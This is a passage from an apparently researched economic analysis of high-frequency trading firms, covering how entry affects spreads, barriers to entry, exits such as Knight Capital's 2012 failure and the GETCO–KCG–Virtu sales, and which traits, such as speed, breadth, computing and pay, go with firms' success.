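Firms that entered a stock after other high-frequency firms had a smaller share of its trading. A firm that entered with no high-frequency rivals accounted for 16.9% of the stock's volume on Alpha in the first month, compared with 1.5% for a firm that entered with six or more. About 70% of trades by firms with no rivals came from posting quotes, compared with about 30% for firms with six or more.

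These results are hard to reconcile with the simple race model, in which the number of firms has no effect on the spread. Brogaard and Garriott instead compare the firms to those in Cournot's model, a standard economic model in which companies compete by choosing how much to supply. With *N* identical firms and a linear demand curve, total volume is proportional to

*N* / (*N* + 1),

and the markup over cost is proportional to

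1 / (*N* + 1).

If a single firm charges a markup of 60 basis points, two firms would charge 40, three would charge 30 and four would charge 24. Each new firm expands the market and lowers the markup, but by less than the one before.

The Alpha results resemble the model's, but the effect of entry fades faster. In the model, the third firm narrows the spread half as much as the second, while on Alpha it narrowed the effective spread only about an eighth as much. One reason may be that a spread can't be narrower than one tick. The comparison is also between different stocks at different times. Brogaard and Garriott had no data on the firms' costs, so they couldn't rule out another explanation for the narrower spreads, that each newcomer undercut the last because its costs were lower.

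They did not measure the firms' revenue directly, but concluded that competition can reduce it because existing firms lost volume and quoted narrower spreads. Market makers' gain on each trade, measured by the market price five seconds later, fell by about 27 basis points after a second quoting firm arrived and by about 5 after a third. Later arrivals had no clear effect.

A large difference in the number of firms may explain why this seems to contradict the Swedish finding that the group's revenue didn't fall as more firms became active. The Swedish sample already had about eight active firms a day in early 2010, while on Alpha the effect on spreads had mostly disappeared by the fourth firm. Both results would make sense if the first few entrants compete away much of the revenue from quoting, and later entrants mostly compete in races whose total value doesn't depend on how many firms take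 part.

### When more competition made trading worse

Breckenfelder reached the opposite conclusion about spreads, using data from Stockholm between June 2009 and January 2010. In a column for VoxEU, a website where economists summarize their research, he describes a reform on October 26, 2009 that reduced the tick size for most large Swedish stocks. He divided the stocks into three groups according to their tick size relative to the share price:

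- **No change:** No high-frequency firms entered these stocks.
- **A smaller tick, but within the range that existed before:** No new firms entered, but high-frequency trading increased. The market stayed as liquid as before or became more so, meaning that investors could trade at least as easily and cheaply.
- **A tick smaller than any before the reform:** High-frequency firms entered, and the market became significantly less liquid.

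High-frequency trading increased in both groups with smaller ticks, so Breckenfelder attributed the harm to competition between the firms rather than to the trading itself. As the firms competed, they did less market making and speculated more on short-term price moves. Speculative trades rose from about 29% to 41% of all high-frequency trading. Competing firms traded in the same direction in about 70% of five-minute periods.

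The number of firms may explain some of the difference between Alpha and Stockholm, but not much. Breckenfelder (2013), an earlier version of the Stockholm study, compares stocks that had one high-frequency firm with stocks that had two. On Alpha, the arrival of a second firm produced the largest improvement. Adding a second firm therefore seems to have helped investors on Alpha and harmed them in Stockholm.

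The firms' strategies are a better explanation. The improvement on Alpha came from newcomers that mostly posted quotes. Alpha was a young exchange with wide spreads, so a firm could make money there by quoting slightly better prices than its only rival. Stockholm handled nearly all trading in its stocks. A newcomer there would have found many traders already quoting, and a smaller tick left less to earn by joining them, so trading against their stale quotes would have been more attractive.

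The two studies also measured different things. The narrower spread on Alpha may partly reflect a new exchange catching up with Toronto, whereas Stockholm had no larger rival to catch up with. In Stockholm, the stocks that attracted new firms were also those whose ticks became exceptionally small. Some of the harm may have come directly from the smaller tick, which lets a trader get ahead of another trader's quote by offering a slightly better price. The comparison with the second group reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because ticks in that group didn't become as small.

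Neither study therefore shows whether entry is generally good for investors. Both suggest that a new firm's best strategy depends on which firms are already in the market. Quoting is profitable while spreads are wide, and picking off other firms' quotes becomes relatively more attractive as spreads narrow.

### What keeps newcomers out

To trade on the floor of the New York Stock Exchange, a firm once had to buy a seat, which could cost millions of dollars. Brogaard and Garriott note that the exchange later charged an initial fee of $5,000 for each cabinet of computers in its data center, plus a monthly fee that depended on electricity use. Small firms can get in. A list that Baron and colleagues compiled from public records names 18 high-frequency trading firms on the Stockholm exchange, including Citadel Securities and Optiver but also much less well-known firms such as Hardcastle Trading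 and WEBB Traders.

Being fast could cost a small firm more than it earns. According to the company accounts that Baron and colleagues collected, Virtu spent 10% of its trading revenue on communications and data in 2014 and another 4.5% on equipment, about $99 million in total. A newcomer with a hundredth of Virtu's revenue that needed a tenth of its connections and machines would take in about $7 million and spend about $10 million on technology alone.

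Baron and colleagues describe fixed costs as small, at about 15% of the firms' total costs, but those firms could spread them over hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. A newcomer has to pay for much of its technology before it has any revenue. The fees that exchanges charge per trade took about a third of Virtu's revenue, but they are less of an obstacle to a newcomer because it pays them only when it trades.

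A firm that holds small positions for short periods needs little capital for trading. In August 2010, a trader had to deposit between $4,500 and $5,625 for each S&P 500 futures contract, which was worth about $50,000. The position of a typical aggressive high-frequency account varied by about 526 contracts over a day, so its deposits would have totaled about $3 million at most. The average high-frequency account traded about $1.8 billion of these contracts a day. A firm also needs money to cover losses and pay its staff while it develops a strategy, but a shortage of trading capital alone is unlikely to keep a good team out of this market.

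**Staff and secrecy.** New firms may find it harder to hire people who know how to do the work. Baron and colleagues note that firms guard their technology and strategies closely, and that employees often sign non-compete and non-disclosure agreements. These agreements can stop them from joining a rival or starting their own firm. Newcomers that can't hire experienced people have to learn by trading, and they may lose money while they do.

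This plausibly explains why startups are rare, but it doesn't explain the Swedish results very well. The firms in that sample all operated internationally, and the first high-frequency firms to enter in 2009 were also large and well established, according to Breckenfelder. Such a firm already has experienced staff and working code when it adds a Swedish stock, so a non-compete agreement can't be why it does badly for two months. More likely, it has to learn how that stock trades, or it is slower than its new competitors.

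Some late entrants have succeeded despite these barriers. XTX Markets started in 2015, about a decade after the industry began growing rapidly and several years after the fastest firms had begun using microwave links. It invested heavily in machine learning and became known for its price predictions rather than its speed. This let it avoid some of the competition on speed, where newcomers are at the greatest disadvantage.

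XTX was a new company, but its team came from GSA Capital, a hedge fund where its founder, Alex Gerko, had already been running an algorithmic trading business. The firm therefore began with people who had worked together and knew how to build a profitable strategy. Secrecy and non-compete agreements make such people and knowledge hard to acquire. XTX's success suggests that a firm with this knowledge can overcome a late start, but it is much weaker evidence about the chances of founders without it.

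Founders who leave a large trading firm bring knowledge with them, but their former employer may try to stop them from using it. In 2009 Mikhail Malyshev, who had led high-frequency trading at Citadel, left and founded Teza Technologies. Citadel went to court to enforce his non-compete agreement. The case delayed Teza but did not prevent it from trading.

Some more recent founders have chosen newer markets. Two former employees of Citadel Securities founded Portofino Technologies in 2021 to trade cryptocurrencies, and a year later the firm announced that it had raised more than $50 million. This shows that investors will finance an experienced team, but not that the firm is profitable. Studies of crypto markets have measured how fast traders react and how much a given kind of trade earns, but they offer little evidence on how many new trading firms survive.

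The same gap exists for the industry as a whole, because no public register records attempts to start a firm. XTX and Teza are well known because they lasted long enough for people to notice them, but we don't know how many other teams tried. If 20 experienced teams started firms in the same years and two did well, the barriers are high, but if only three started and two did well, the main obstacle may be that few people try.

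## How firms leave the industry

A large firm that exits, unlike a failed startup, usually leaves some record, such as a regulator's order or a buyer's announcement. These records show four main kinds of exit.

A firm can fail suddenly, when one loss destroys its capital within hours or days. It can close slowly, when its owners stop trading because the business no longer earns enough. It can also be sold to another company while it is still trading. A firm that withdraws from only one market or stock keeps its staff and code and carries on trading elsewhere.

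When a firm closes slowly, whole teams can move to another company. Infinium Capital Management, founded in 2003, stopped trading after a period of financial trouble. Reuters reported that the currency broker FXCM and a subsidiary took over five of its trading desks and 48 employees to start a new venture, V3 Markets.

A sale passes on more, because the buyer gets both the code and the people who understand it, though those people may not stay. In 2007 Citigroup paid $680 million for Automated Trading Desk. Advanced Trading's *Eladian Closure an Ominous Sign for High-Frequency Trading* credits Steve Swanson and Peter Kent with creating that firm. They later founded Eladian Partners. Unlike XTX, it failed despite its founders' experience, closing when stock trading slowed.

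Some departures are harder to classify. *Inside the Machine*, a 2010 magazine article by Peltz, described Tradeworx as a 25-person firm that traded about 40 million shares a day with about $6 million of its own capital. The firm later split in two. According to WatersTechnology's *The Curious Case of the Trader–Vendor*, a private equity firm bought part of the trading business, by then called Blueshift, while the other half of Tradeworx concentrated on providing technology.

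### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The best-documented sudden failure is that of Knight Capital, a broker and market maker whose trading, for itself and for customers, made up about a tenth of all US share trading in 2011 and 2012. Knight was only partly a high-frequency trading firm, because much of its business was filling retail investors' orders. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), in a case Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

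The fault was in a program called SMARS, which received "parent" orders from Knight's other systems and split them into "child" orders for the exchanges. An old function in the program, Power Peg, sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 it moved the counter to a different part of the program and didn't retest Power Peg. From then on, Power Peg would have kept sending orders indefinitely if switched on.

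In July 2012 Knight prepared SMARS for a new New York Stock Exchange program for retail orders, due to start on August 1. The new code was supposed to replace an old function, Power Peg, and reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the new code to seven of the eight SMARS servers and missed the last one. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.

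On August 1 the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg. SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of child orders, which led to over 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with unwanted holdings of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion more than it owned in 74 others. It lost more than $460 million on these positions, compared with reported pre-tax earnings of $150 million for all of 2010.

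Staff had a chance to stop this before trading began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled." Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and employees generally didn't read them. After the losses started, Knight tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

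Several missing controls made the error much more expensive. Knight had no check that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders entering it. The unwanted shares collected in an account with a $2 million position limit, but exceeding the limit didn't block further orders. The main risk-monitoring screen showed positions without their limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically after a certain loss, so the firm knew how to build such a control.

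Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its market-making desks mistakenly generated quotes from leftover test data and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It changed that system but didn't consider whether its other systems could send bad orders. The SEC concluded that a simple second check of the new code's installation could have prevented the August losses.

The broken function had been on Knight's servers for seven years without causing a loss. Competition can gradually weaken a slow market maker as faster rivals win its trades, but it hardly penalizes a firm for a rare fault until that fault causes a loss. A long record of profits is therefore weak evidence that a firm's controls work.

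### From Knight to KCG to Virtu

Knight survived as a company for less than a year after the loss. In a notice about its rescue, Knight Capital Group (2012) said the loss had caused a liquidity crisis that would have threatened its ability to keep operating. On August 6 a group of investors provided $400 million in exchange for preferred stock convertible into about 267 million ordinary shares, or $1.50 a share. According to Arab News' *Knight Capital gets $400 million rescue*, the investors got a 73% stake, leaving the existing owners with a minority, and Knight's shares were trading at $3.11 that afternoon. Two large brokerages were already sending Knight orders again.

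GETCO, a competitor that had helped rescue Knight, soon tried to buy the whole firm, and so did Virtu. In December 2012, after a short bidding war, Knight accepted an offer from GETCO worth about $1.4 billion, according to Fox Business' *High-Speed Trader Getco Reveals 82% Dive in Profits*. The two firms merged into KCG Holdings on July 1, 2013.

Virtu Financial (2017) announced on July 20, 2017 that it had completed its purchase of KCG, which GETCO and Knight had combined to form four years earlier. Virtu paid about $1.4 billion, roughly what GETCO had agreed to pay for Knight alone. The two prices aren't strictly comparable, because a company can pay out cash or sell parts of itself between deals, but they give little reason to think that combining the firms had created much value.

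Virtu planned to cut parts of KCG after buying it. Markets Media's *KCG Holding Accepts Virtu's Terms* lists planned savings of $70 million from combining technology, communications and data processing, and $180 million from offices, overhead and duplicated functions. Virtu expected to lose $42 million in revenue, which left a net gain of $208 million. It also planned to cut back trading strategies that didn't earn enough, so its managers would decide which of KCG's strategies survived.

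In the last quarter of 2017, Virtu's market-making income was $204 million, up 50% from the quarter before, according to Markets Media. Virtu already owned KCG for most of that earlier quarter, so adding KCG's revenue doesn't fully explain the increase. But one quarter isn't enough to tell whether Virtu was running the business better or market conditions had improved.

Counted by company name, Knight, GETCO and KCG would be three exits. Some of their staff and software probably remained through both deals, although outsiders can't tell how much.

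### Falling revenue and the cost of speed

Knight's accident came during a bad period for the whole industry. The consultancy Tabb Group estimated that high-frequency traders' revenue from trading shares fell from $7.2 billion in 2009 to $1.1 billion in 2016, as Markets Media reported. Deutsche Bank Research's *High Frequency Trading Reaching Limits* reports that average profit per share traded in the US fell by less, from a tenth of a cent in 2009 to a twentieth in 2015.

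The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If revenue per share halved, the firms would have had to trade about 70% fewer shares for their revenue to fall by 85%. Their part of US share trading fell only from about 60% to about 50%, so the whole market would have had to shrink by more than 60%, and it didn't. The direction of the change is therefore much more certain than its size.

The table shows the effect on one leading firm, GETCO. It gives GETCO's costs as a percentage of total revenue, calculated from its audited *Consolidated Financial Statements*.

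| | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue (million dollars) | 867 | 915 | 552 |
| Exchange, regulatory and execution fees | 35.0% | 31.6% | 33.7% |
| Pay and benefits | 25.6% | 26.8% | 29.3% |
| Colocation and data lines | 6.4% | 8.9% | 15.2% |
| Depreciation and amortization | 5.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Other costs | 5.7% | 6.6% | 10.7% |
| All costs | 78.1% | 78.9% | 95.2% |

GETCO's revenue fell by 40% in 2012, while its costs fell less sharply, from $722 million to $525 million, and so took up a larger share of revenue. Trading fees and pay each fell by about a third, because a firm that trades less pays lower fees and smaller bonuses. But GETCO still needed the same fast connections, and its spending on colocation and data lines rose slightly, to $84 million. In the first nine months of 2012 it spent more than three times as much on them as in all of 2008, according to DealBook's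 *In First Disclosure, Getco Reports Years of Sagging Profit* (2013).

GETCO made $26.4 million before tax in 2012, but $25.8 million of its revenue was income from investments, so the rest of the business roughly broke even. City A.M.'s *High-frequency trading firm Getco struggles* gives a net profit of $24.6 million for the first nine months. The full-year figure was $16.2 million, which implies a loss of about $8 million in the last quarter, perhaps partly because of the costs of the Knight deal. In the second quarter of 2013, GETCO's market-making business earned $118.4 million and cost $120.3 million to run, according to a filing by KCG Holdings (2013).

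Knight's costs had also been rising as a share of revenue well before the accident, from about 80% in 2009 to 87% in 2010, as calculated from its reported revenue and pre-tax earnings.

Virtu did better than GETCO. In the accounts that Baron and colleagues collected, Virtu spent 10% of its trading revenue on communications and data in 2014, compared with GETCO's 17% in 2012. Virtu started only in 2008 and had annual revenue of $665 million by 2013, according to Renaissance Capital's *High-frequency trading firm Virtu Financial files for an IPO* (2014). A young firm could evidently grow while the industry's revenue from shares was shrinking.

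Calmer markets explain part of the squeeze. When prices move less, market makers have fewer chances to earn the spread, and the spread tends to narrow. The stock analyst Richard Repetto told Markets Media that the firms' results were "exponentially tied to volatility" and that he didn't think changes in market structure had caused the decline.

Firms can lose revenue when the whole market is quiet, but they can also lose business to others, as GETCO did. GETCO calculated that its share of US stock trading fell from as much as 19% in 2009 to about 3% in the second quarter of 2013. In the last year of that decline, its share fell by about 2 percentage points, while the market's total volume fell by only 4%. These figures imply that GETCO's own volume fell by roughly 40% that year, almost entirely because the trading went elsewhere. GETCO blamed growing competition, but also brokers that filled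 customers' orders from their own inventory instead of sending them to an exchange, so not all of the lost business went to better high-frequency traders.

Tabb's estimate also leaves out the markets these firms were expanding into. Business Insider's *High-frequency traders are now dominating another huge market* described a 2015 ranking of firms on BrokerTec, a leading electronic platform for US government bonds. Eight of the top ten weren't banks, and they included Jump Trading, Citadel, Teza, DRW and KCG. A firm that earned less from shares may have been shifting its effort to bonds or currencies.

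### What became of nine leading firms

Deutsche Bank Research noted that there is too little data to compare the number of high-frequency firms over time. The alternative is to take a list of firms from one date and find out what happened to each. The list must predate the outcomes to avoid survivorship bias.

In 2010 Peltz named nine firms in the industry's top tier, three of which have since become part of other companies. GETCO became part of Virtu, which is well documented. The encyclopedia entry *DRW Trading Group* reports that DRW bought RGM Advisors in 2017. The evidence for Sun Trading is weaker and consists of a mention among acquired firms in All About Alpha's *High Frequency Trading Firms Fast Faster Fastest*.

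Two other firms, DRW and Hudson River Trading, are still active. Schroer's *Making Trades* listed both among Chicago's trading firms in August 2025, and Hudson River was building an AI lab in October 2026.

The record for the other four stops much earlier. Fin24's *US SEC targets firms in trading probe* (2014) names Allston, Tradebot and an affiliate of Tower among the firms the SEC was seeking information about. According to Burns's *Meeting with High Frequency Trading Firms* (2010), Quantlab's general counsel met the SEC's chair in June 2010.

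| Firm in 2010 | Outcome | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| GETCO | Sold | Merger with Knight in 2013, sale to Virtu in 2017 |
| RGM Advisors | Sold | Sale to DRW in 2017 |
| Sun Trading | Sold | Undated list of acquisitions |
| DRW | Independent | Active in 2025 |
| Hudson River Trading | Independent | Active in 2026 |
| Allston Trading | Unknown | Active in 2014 |
| Tower Research Capital | Unknown | Affiliate active in 2014 |
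| Tradebot Systems | Unknown | Active in 2014 |
| Quantlab Financial | Unknown | Active in 2010 |

At least three of the nine left as independent firms over 16 years, all through sales. If the four unknown firms survived, the average exit rate was

1 − (6/9)^(1/16) ≈ 2.5% a year.

If all four unknown firms left, the exit rate was about 9% a year. The lower figure is probably closer to the truth, because journalists report the sale of a leading firm and have little reason to mention a private firm that keeps trading. But nine firms is a very small sample. Even if the unknown firms all survived, three exits out of nine are compatible with a true 16-year exit rate anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

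Peltz's choice of firms matters even more than the unknown cases. He cited an estimate of 200 to 400 high-frequency firms, so his nine made up at most about 5% of the industry, and he chose them because they were large. A large firm can survive a bad year more easily than a small one, and a rival is more likely to want to buy it. Small firms probably closed more often, and few people would have noticed. The nine had also survived the industry's first years before he chose them.

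Two other lists would give very different answers, but neither can be used to estimate an exit rate. The six firms that All About Alpha names (Chopper, Infinium, Teza, RGM, Sun and GETCO) are all gone or have changed hands, because the article is about acquisitions. Every firm on Schroer's 2025 list has survived, because the list describes firms operating in 2025.

Sources also disagree about what counts as a sale. All About Alpha lists Infinium as an acquisition, but Infinium's president told Reuters that the company was winding down after selling some of its parts. Chopper's case is clearer, because Law360's *DRW Buys High-Speed Trading Rival Amid Industry Scrutiny* reported DRW's announcement that it was buying the firm. Teza is also on All About Alpha's list, although it was among the top three firms on BrokerTec in 2015. Its case is less clear because the list gives no details, so someone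 could have bought either the whole company or just its high-frequency business.

A firm's name can disappear while its business continues. According to *Voltaire Capital and the prop shop that changed its spots*, a London startup entered the industry by buying a high-frequency firm in Chicago, which it planned to rename.

### How fast the industry selects

The nine firms from 2010 don't support the claim, sometimes made, that competition quickly removes weak high-frequency trading firms. None is known to have closed outright. Even if all four firms whose fate is unknown did close, that would be 44% over 16 years, about the same as for US factories. In the manufacturing data that Foster and colleagues reviewed, factories that closed within ten years had employed 28% of workers at the start. At a constant rate, that is about 3.2% a year, or 41% over 16 years.

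The comparison leaves out the three sales because a factory that changes owners and keeps running hasn't closed. It is still rough because the factory figures come from an earlier period and give more weight to large factories, while the trading figures count each large firm equally. A fair comparison for small trading firms would need a complete list of them from some past date, and no such list is public.

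Large trading firms may last because their costs are flexible. GETCO made a small profit in 2012 despite losing 40% of its revenue in a year. Fees and pay made up about two-thirds of its costs, and both shrank with its business. It still had $428 million in cash at the end of the year. A firm like this can decline for a long time before it runs out of money, so its owners can look for a buyer while the business still has value.

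Selection looks much faster when measured by account exits or market share than by closures. In the S&P 500 futures study, the bottom third of aggressive and mixed accounts all left within a year and a half, though a company could close one account and continue elsewhere. GETCO lost more than four-fifths of its share of US stock trading in about four years without closing.

The label "fast-selecting" therefore describes how trading moves between firms better than it describes whether firms survive. Sudden failures like Knight's are an exception, but even Knight was sold rather than closed. A study of selection should follow each firm's share of trading, because a count of closures would have missed most of GETCO's decline.

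## Which traits of firms go with success

GETCO lost most of its share of US stock trading while rivals gained, so the rivals presumably had something that GETCO lacked. Today's leaders, Jane Street, Citadel Securities, Hudson River Trading and XTX Markets, all hire mathematicians, spend heavily on computing and say little in public. Some firms that failed did the same, so these traits are not enough to explain the leaders' success.

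Competition favors a trait if it raises a firm's growth or its chance of survival. A trait that successful firms share may have no effect on either, or may be a result of success. Some traits make a firm grow faster but also fail more often.

The table shows whether the evidence for each trait is causal, correlational or anecdotal, and lists counterexamples. Evidence counts as causal if something other than a firm's own success changed the trait and researchers compared the affected firms with others. It is correlational if more successful firms tend to have more of the trait, and anecdotal if it rests on one or two well-known cases.

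| Trait | Evidence that it helps | Had it and did badly | Lacked it and did well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being faster than rivals | Causal, but from only seven cases | GETCO | XTX Markets |
| Trading in many markets | Correlational | GETCO | XTX Markets, at first |
| Retained profit and partners' capital | Correlational | Long-Term Capital Management | Some futures traders around 2010 |
| Computing and machine learning | Correlational | Sentient Investment Management | Most market makers before 2018 |
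| High pay | Correlational, probably a result of success | GETCO | – |
| Private ownership and secrecy | Correlational | GETCO | Virtu |
| Bonuses based on the whole firm's results | Anecdotal | Jane Street in July 2026 | – |
| Central risk control | Anecdotal | Jane Street in July 2026 | Knight Capital, until 2012 |
| Human judgment on large positions | Anecdotal | Jane Street in July 2026 | – |

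Relative speed is the only trait with causal evidence linking it to success, and that evidence comes from the colocation upgrades in Stockholm. Long-Term Capital Management and Sentient were hedge funds, so they are weaker counterexamples than the trading firms.

### Why a list of winners misleads

Suppose 80% of all trading firms, good and bad, hire mathematicians, and that this makes no difference to their results. Four leading firms would all have the trait 41% of the time, since 0.8⁴ is 0.41. If only 10% of firms had it, all four would have it by chance once in 10,000 times. Drawing conclusions from the leaders alone is called survivorship bias. To avoid it, we would need to know how common their shared traits were among the firms that failed, and nobody has a list of those firms.

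The four leaders are also an unrepresentative sample because outsiders know most about firms that borrow. Trading firms are secretive, and their results often come out when they seek debt, according to The Star's *Jane Street scores US$10.6bil in trading haul* (2024). Borrowing may therefore look like a trait of successful firms simply because outsiders seldom see the results of successful firms that don't borrow.

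The same filter applies to bad news. Jane Street's loss in July 2026 became public while the firm was refinancing its debt. A firm with no lenders to inform might have kept a similar loss private.

### Trading in many markets

All four leaders trade in many markets, and there is a good reason to expect this to help. Suppose a firm trades in *n* markets of equal size. In each one, its average daily revenue is *s* times the day-to-day standard deviation, and the correlation between any two markets' results is *ρ*. For the firm as a whole, the ratio of average revenue to its standard deviation is

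*s*√*n* / √(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

The median firm in the Swedish data had a ratio of average daily revenue to its standard deviation of about 0.10, so if its daily revenue followed a bell curve, it would lose money on 46% of days. A firm that did equally well in each of 100 unrelated markets would have a ratio of 1 and lose money on only 16% of days. It could then take larger positions with the same capital. But if its revenues in any two markets had a correlation of just 0.05, it would lose money on 34% of days, and adding thousands more markets would barely help.

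When Virtu filed to go public in 2014, it reported one losing day in 1,238 trading days. A firm with the median Swedish firm's daily Sharpe ratio of 0.10 in each market would need to trade in about 1,000 unrelated markets to match that record. Virtu traded more than 10,000 instruments, but many of them move together, so it probably also did better than the median Swedish firm in each one.

This explains why breadth makes revenue steadier. It is harder to tell whether breadth makes firms grow, because a firm that is already growing can afford to enter more markets. GETCO traded shares, bonds, currencies and futures but still shrank. XTX began mainly in currencies and expanded into other markets after it had succeeded there. Entering new markets also costs money at first, as the Swedish newcomers' results suggest.

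### Retained profit and partners' capital

A firm that keeps its profits can grow faster than one that pays them out. If two firms each earn 40% a year on their capital, and one keeps three-quarters of its profit while the other keeps a quarter, their capital grows by 30% and 10% a year. After five years, the first has 3.7 times its original capital and the second 1.6 times.

The difference matters only if the larger firm can still find trades that earn 40%. It can't do that in a race for a stale quote, because the profit is limited by the number of shares on offer. A typical aggressive account in S&P 500 futures needed only about $3 million in deposits in 2010. Capital is more useful to a firm that holds positions for days, as Jane Street may do in its exchange-traded fund business, or one that offers to trade very large amounts at once.

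The leaders have also relied on borrowed money. According to Capital Brief's *Jane Street beats JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs with record USD10.1b trading haul*, Jane Street borrowed more than $5 billion between January 2024 and the summer of 2025. Virtu Financial, whose revenue is now much smaller than Jane Street's, is trying to catch up. Its new chief executive, Aaron Simons, told analysts in late 2025 that the firm would invest in infrastructure, hire more talent and expand its capital base.

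One clear advantage of partners' capital over outside investors' money is that nobody outside the firm can withdraw it after a bad month. But it doesn't protect a firm from its lenders. Long-Term Capital Management returned $2.7 billion to outside investors at the end of 1997, which left its partners with a larger stake. In 1998 it lost more than $4 billion, and a group of banks had to rescue it.

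Successful firms build up capital by retaining profits, so having a lot of it is weak evidence that capital made them successful. A better test would be a case where a firm's capital changed for reasons unrelated to its trading skill. Jane Street's July loss comes close, because a large part of it came from an investment in someone else's fund. If capital limited Jane Street's short-term trading, that trading should have become less profitable after the loss, but a partner told staff that it seemed "more profitable than ever". This is only weak evidence that capital was not the limit, because the partner had reason to reassure people and the firm still had much more capital than at the start of the year.

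### From speed to prediction and computing

McMurray argues that competition among trading firms is now about who has the most computing power, and the firms seem to agree. Jane Street has built a data center in Texas and invested early in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power. Hudson River Trading's head of AI expects the firm's computing power to grow exponentially next year, according to *哈德逊河交易公司季度营收创纪录 受益于市场剧烈波动* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site Sina Finance (新浪财经).

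Computing on this scale is too expensive for most firms. In August 2026 it cost $2.71 an hour to rent an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip for training AI models, up from $1.96 the previous November, according to eFinancialCareers' *What a Jane Street partner said about losing $15bn in July alone*. If XTX's 25,000 processors were all H100s and it rented them at that price around the clock, they would cost

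25,000 × $2.71 × 8,760 hours ≈ $590 million a year.

XTX may own older or cheaper chips, so this is only a guide to what a newcomer would have to spend. Hedgeweek's *Hudson River Trading racks up record $11.4bn revenue amid market volatility* puts that firm's net profit for the second quarter of 2026 at $7.4 billion, enough to pay such a bill for 12 years. One year of that bill would take about an eighth of Virtu's annual revenue, at its rate that quarter.

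The correlation between computing and success in these figures is hard to interpret. Hudson River's high earnings let it buy more chips, whether or not the chips produced those earnings. Market conditions also had a large effect. Hedgeweek's *Citadel Securities posts record $7.3bn trading revenue* reports that the firm's revenue in the same quarter more than tripled from a year earlier, helped by unusually volatile markets. Its models are unlikely to have improved that much in a year.

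But volatility doesn't explain the differences between firms. According to Finance Magnates' *Virtu Revenue Hits $1.19 Billion, but Q2 Profit Slips*, Virtu's revenue rose by only 19% in that quarter while its costs rose by 30%, so its profit fell. Virtu built its business by competing on speed, and it now earns about a tenth of what Hudson River does. This may be because speed is no longer the decisive advantage or, more simply, because Virtu had less exposure to the AI-related stocks that moved most.

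**How much revenue could races explain?** In 2025 Jane Street earned $39.6 billion, Hudson River about $12.3 billion and Citadel Securities about $12.2 billion, according to Hedgeweek's *Jane Street outpaces rivals with record $40bn trading haul*. Aquilina and colleagues' highest estimate for races in shares worldwide in 2018 is $8.4 billion, or 13% of the three firms' total. Markets have grown since then, and races also happen outside shares, but the estimate would have to be several times too low for races to account for most of these firms' revenue.

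The largest firms now earn most of their revenue from something other than winning races, but much of that revenue may still depend on speed. If two firms' models predict the same price move, the faster firm trades first, and the price has already changed by the time the slower one can trade. A firm with good predictions can ignore speed only if its rivals can't make the same predictions. Firms could also start a new arms race in computing, in which they all double their spending and their ranking stays the same.

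Machine learning alone has not been enough to make a firm succeed. Sentient Investment Management, a hedge fund that used large amounts of computing to evolve its trading strategies, closed in 2018 after less than two years of managing outside money. Until at least 2018, most of the market makers MacKenzie interviewed made money with little more than weighted sums of a few signals.

Repeating the Stockholm comparison today would provide better evidence. If firms that moved up in the speed ranking no longer gained revenue, speed would have lost much of its value. Chip deliveries could provide a similar test for computing. A supplier might deliver late to some firms for reasons unrelated to how well they trade. If those firms fell behind and then caught up once their chips arrived, that would be good evidence that computing causes success. Regulators could also break down each firm's revenue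 by how long it held its positions. Growth in revenue from trades that last minutes or days would point to prediction and capital, while growth from trades that last less than a second would point to speed.

### Pay, ownership and secrecy

*Jane Street's UK pay* (McMurray, 2026) reports that Jane Street paid its staff an average of $2.7 million in 2025. The firm isn't unusually generous when pay is measured as a share of revenue. It pays more per person because it earns more revenue per person, though high pay might also help a firm attract and keep the best people. With about 3,500 employees, Jane Street spent roughly $9.5 billion on pay, which was 24% of its trading revenue. GETCO spent 26% to 29% of its revenue on pay between 2010 and 2012, as its business shrank.

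Its British accounts show the same pattern. Spending on staff almost doubled to $1.48 billion, or nearly $1.9 million per employee, while the number of employees rose by about a sixth, to 790. Pay seems to follow results closely, so success raising pay probably explains most of the correlation between the two.

How a firm divides its bonuses may matter more than their size. According to eFinancialCareers, Jane Street bases pay on the whole firm's results rather than each trader's own profit. This could discourage reckless bets. Suppose a trader gets 10% of any profit, pays nothing toward losses, and makes a bet with an even chance of winning or losing $10 million. On average, the bet is worth nothing to the firm but $500,000 to the trader. A trader paid from the combined profits of 3,500 people would gain almost nothing by making it. The evidence that this has helped Jane Street is anecdotal,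 because the firm differs from its rivals in many other ways.

Shared pay also can't correct a mistake that the people in charge make together. Butcher (2026), in *Jane Street's big white men with sparse LinkedIn profiles*, cites Bloomberg's finding that 26 people run Jane Street, nine of them on its management committee. Such people have a lot of their own money at stake, which gives them just as much reason to pursue a large gain as to be careful.

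Jane Street's refinancing in August 2026 gives a rough price for secrecy. The firm no longer has to disclose its profits publicly, but the refinancing cost about $200 million up front and will cost another $200 million a year compared with the debt it replaced, according to Financial Times figures that eFinancialCareers quotes. The extra annual cost is about 0.5% of the firm's 2025 revenue. Its partners evidently thought the new terms were worth that much, although the benefits included fixed interest rates as well as privacy.

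This shows what the partners believe about secrecy, and they could be wrong. Virtu has published its accounts since 2015, and its revenue has grown several times over, partly through acquisitions. GETCO was privately owned during its decline.

### Jane Street's July 2026 loss

Jane Street lost about $15 billion in July 2026, its first month of negative trading revenue since 2016. The loss came from several weeks of falling prices for assets it already owned, not from a software fault like Knight Capital's.

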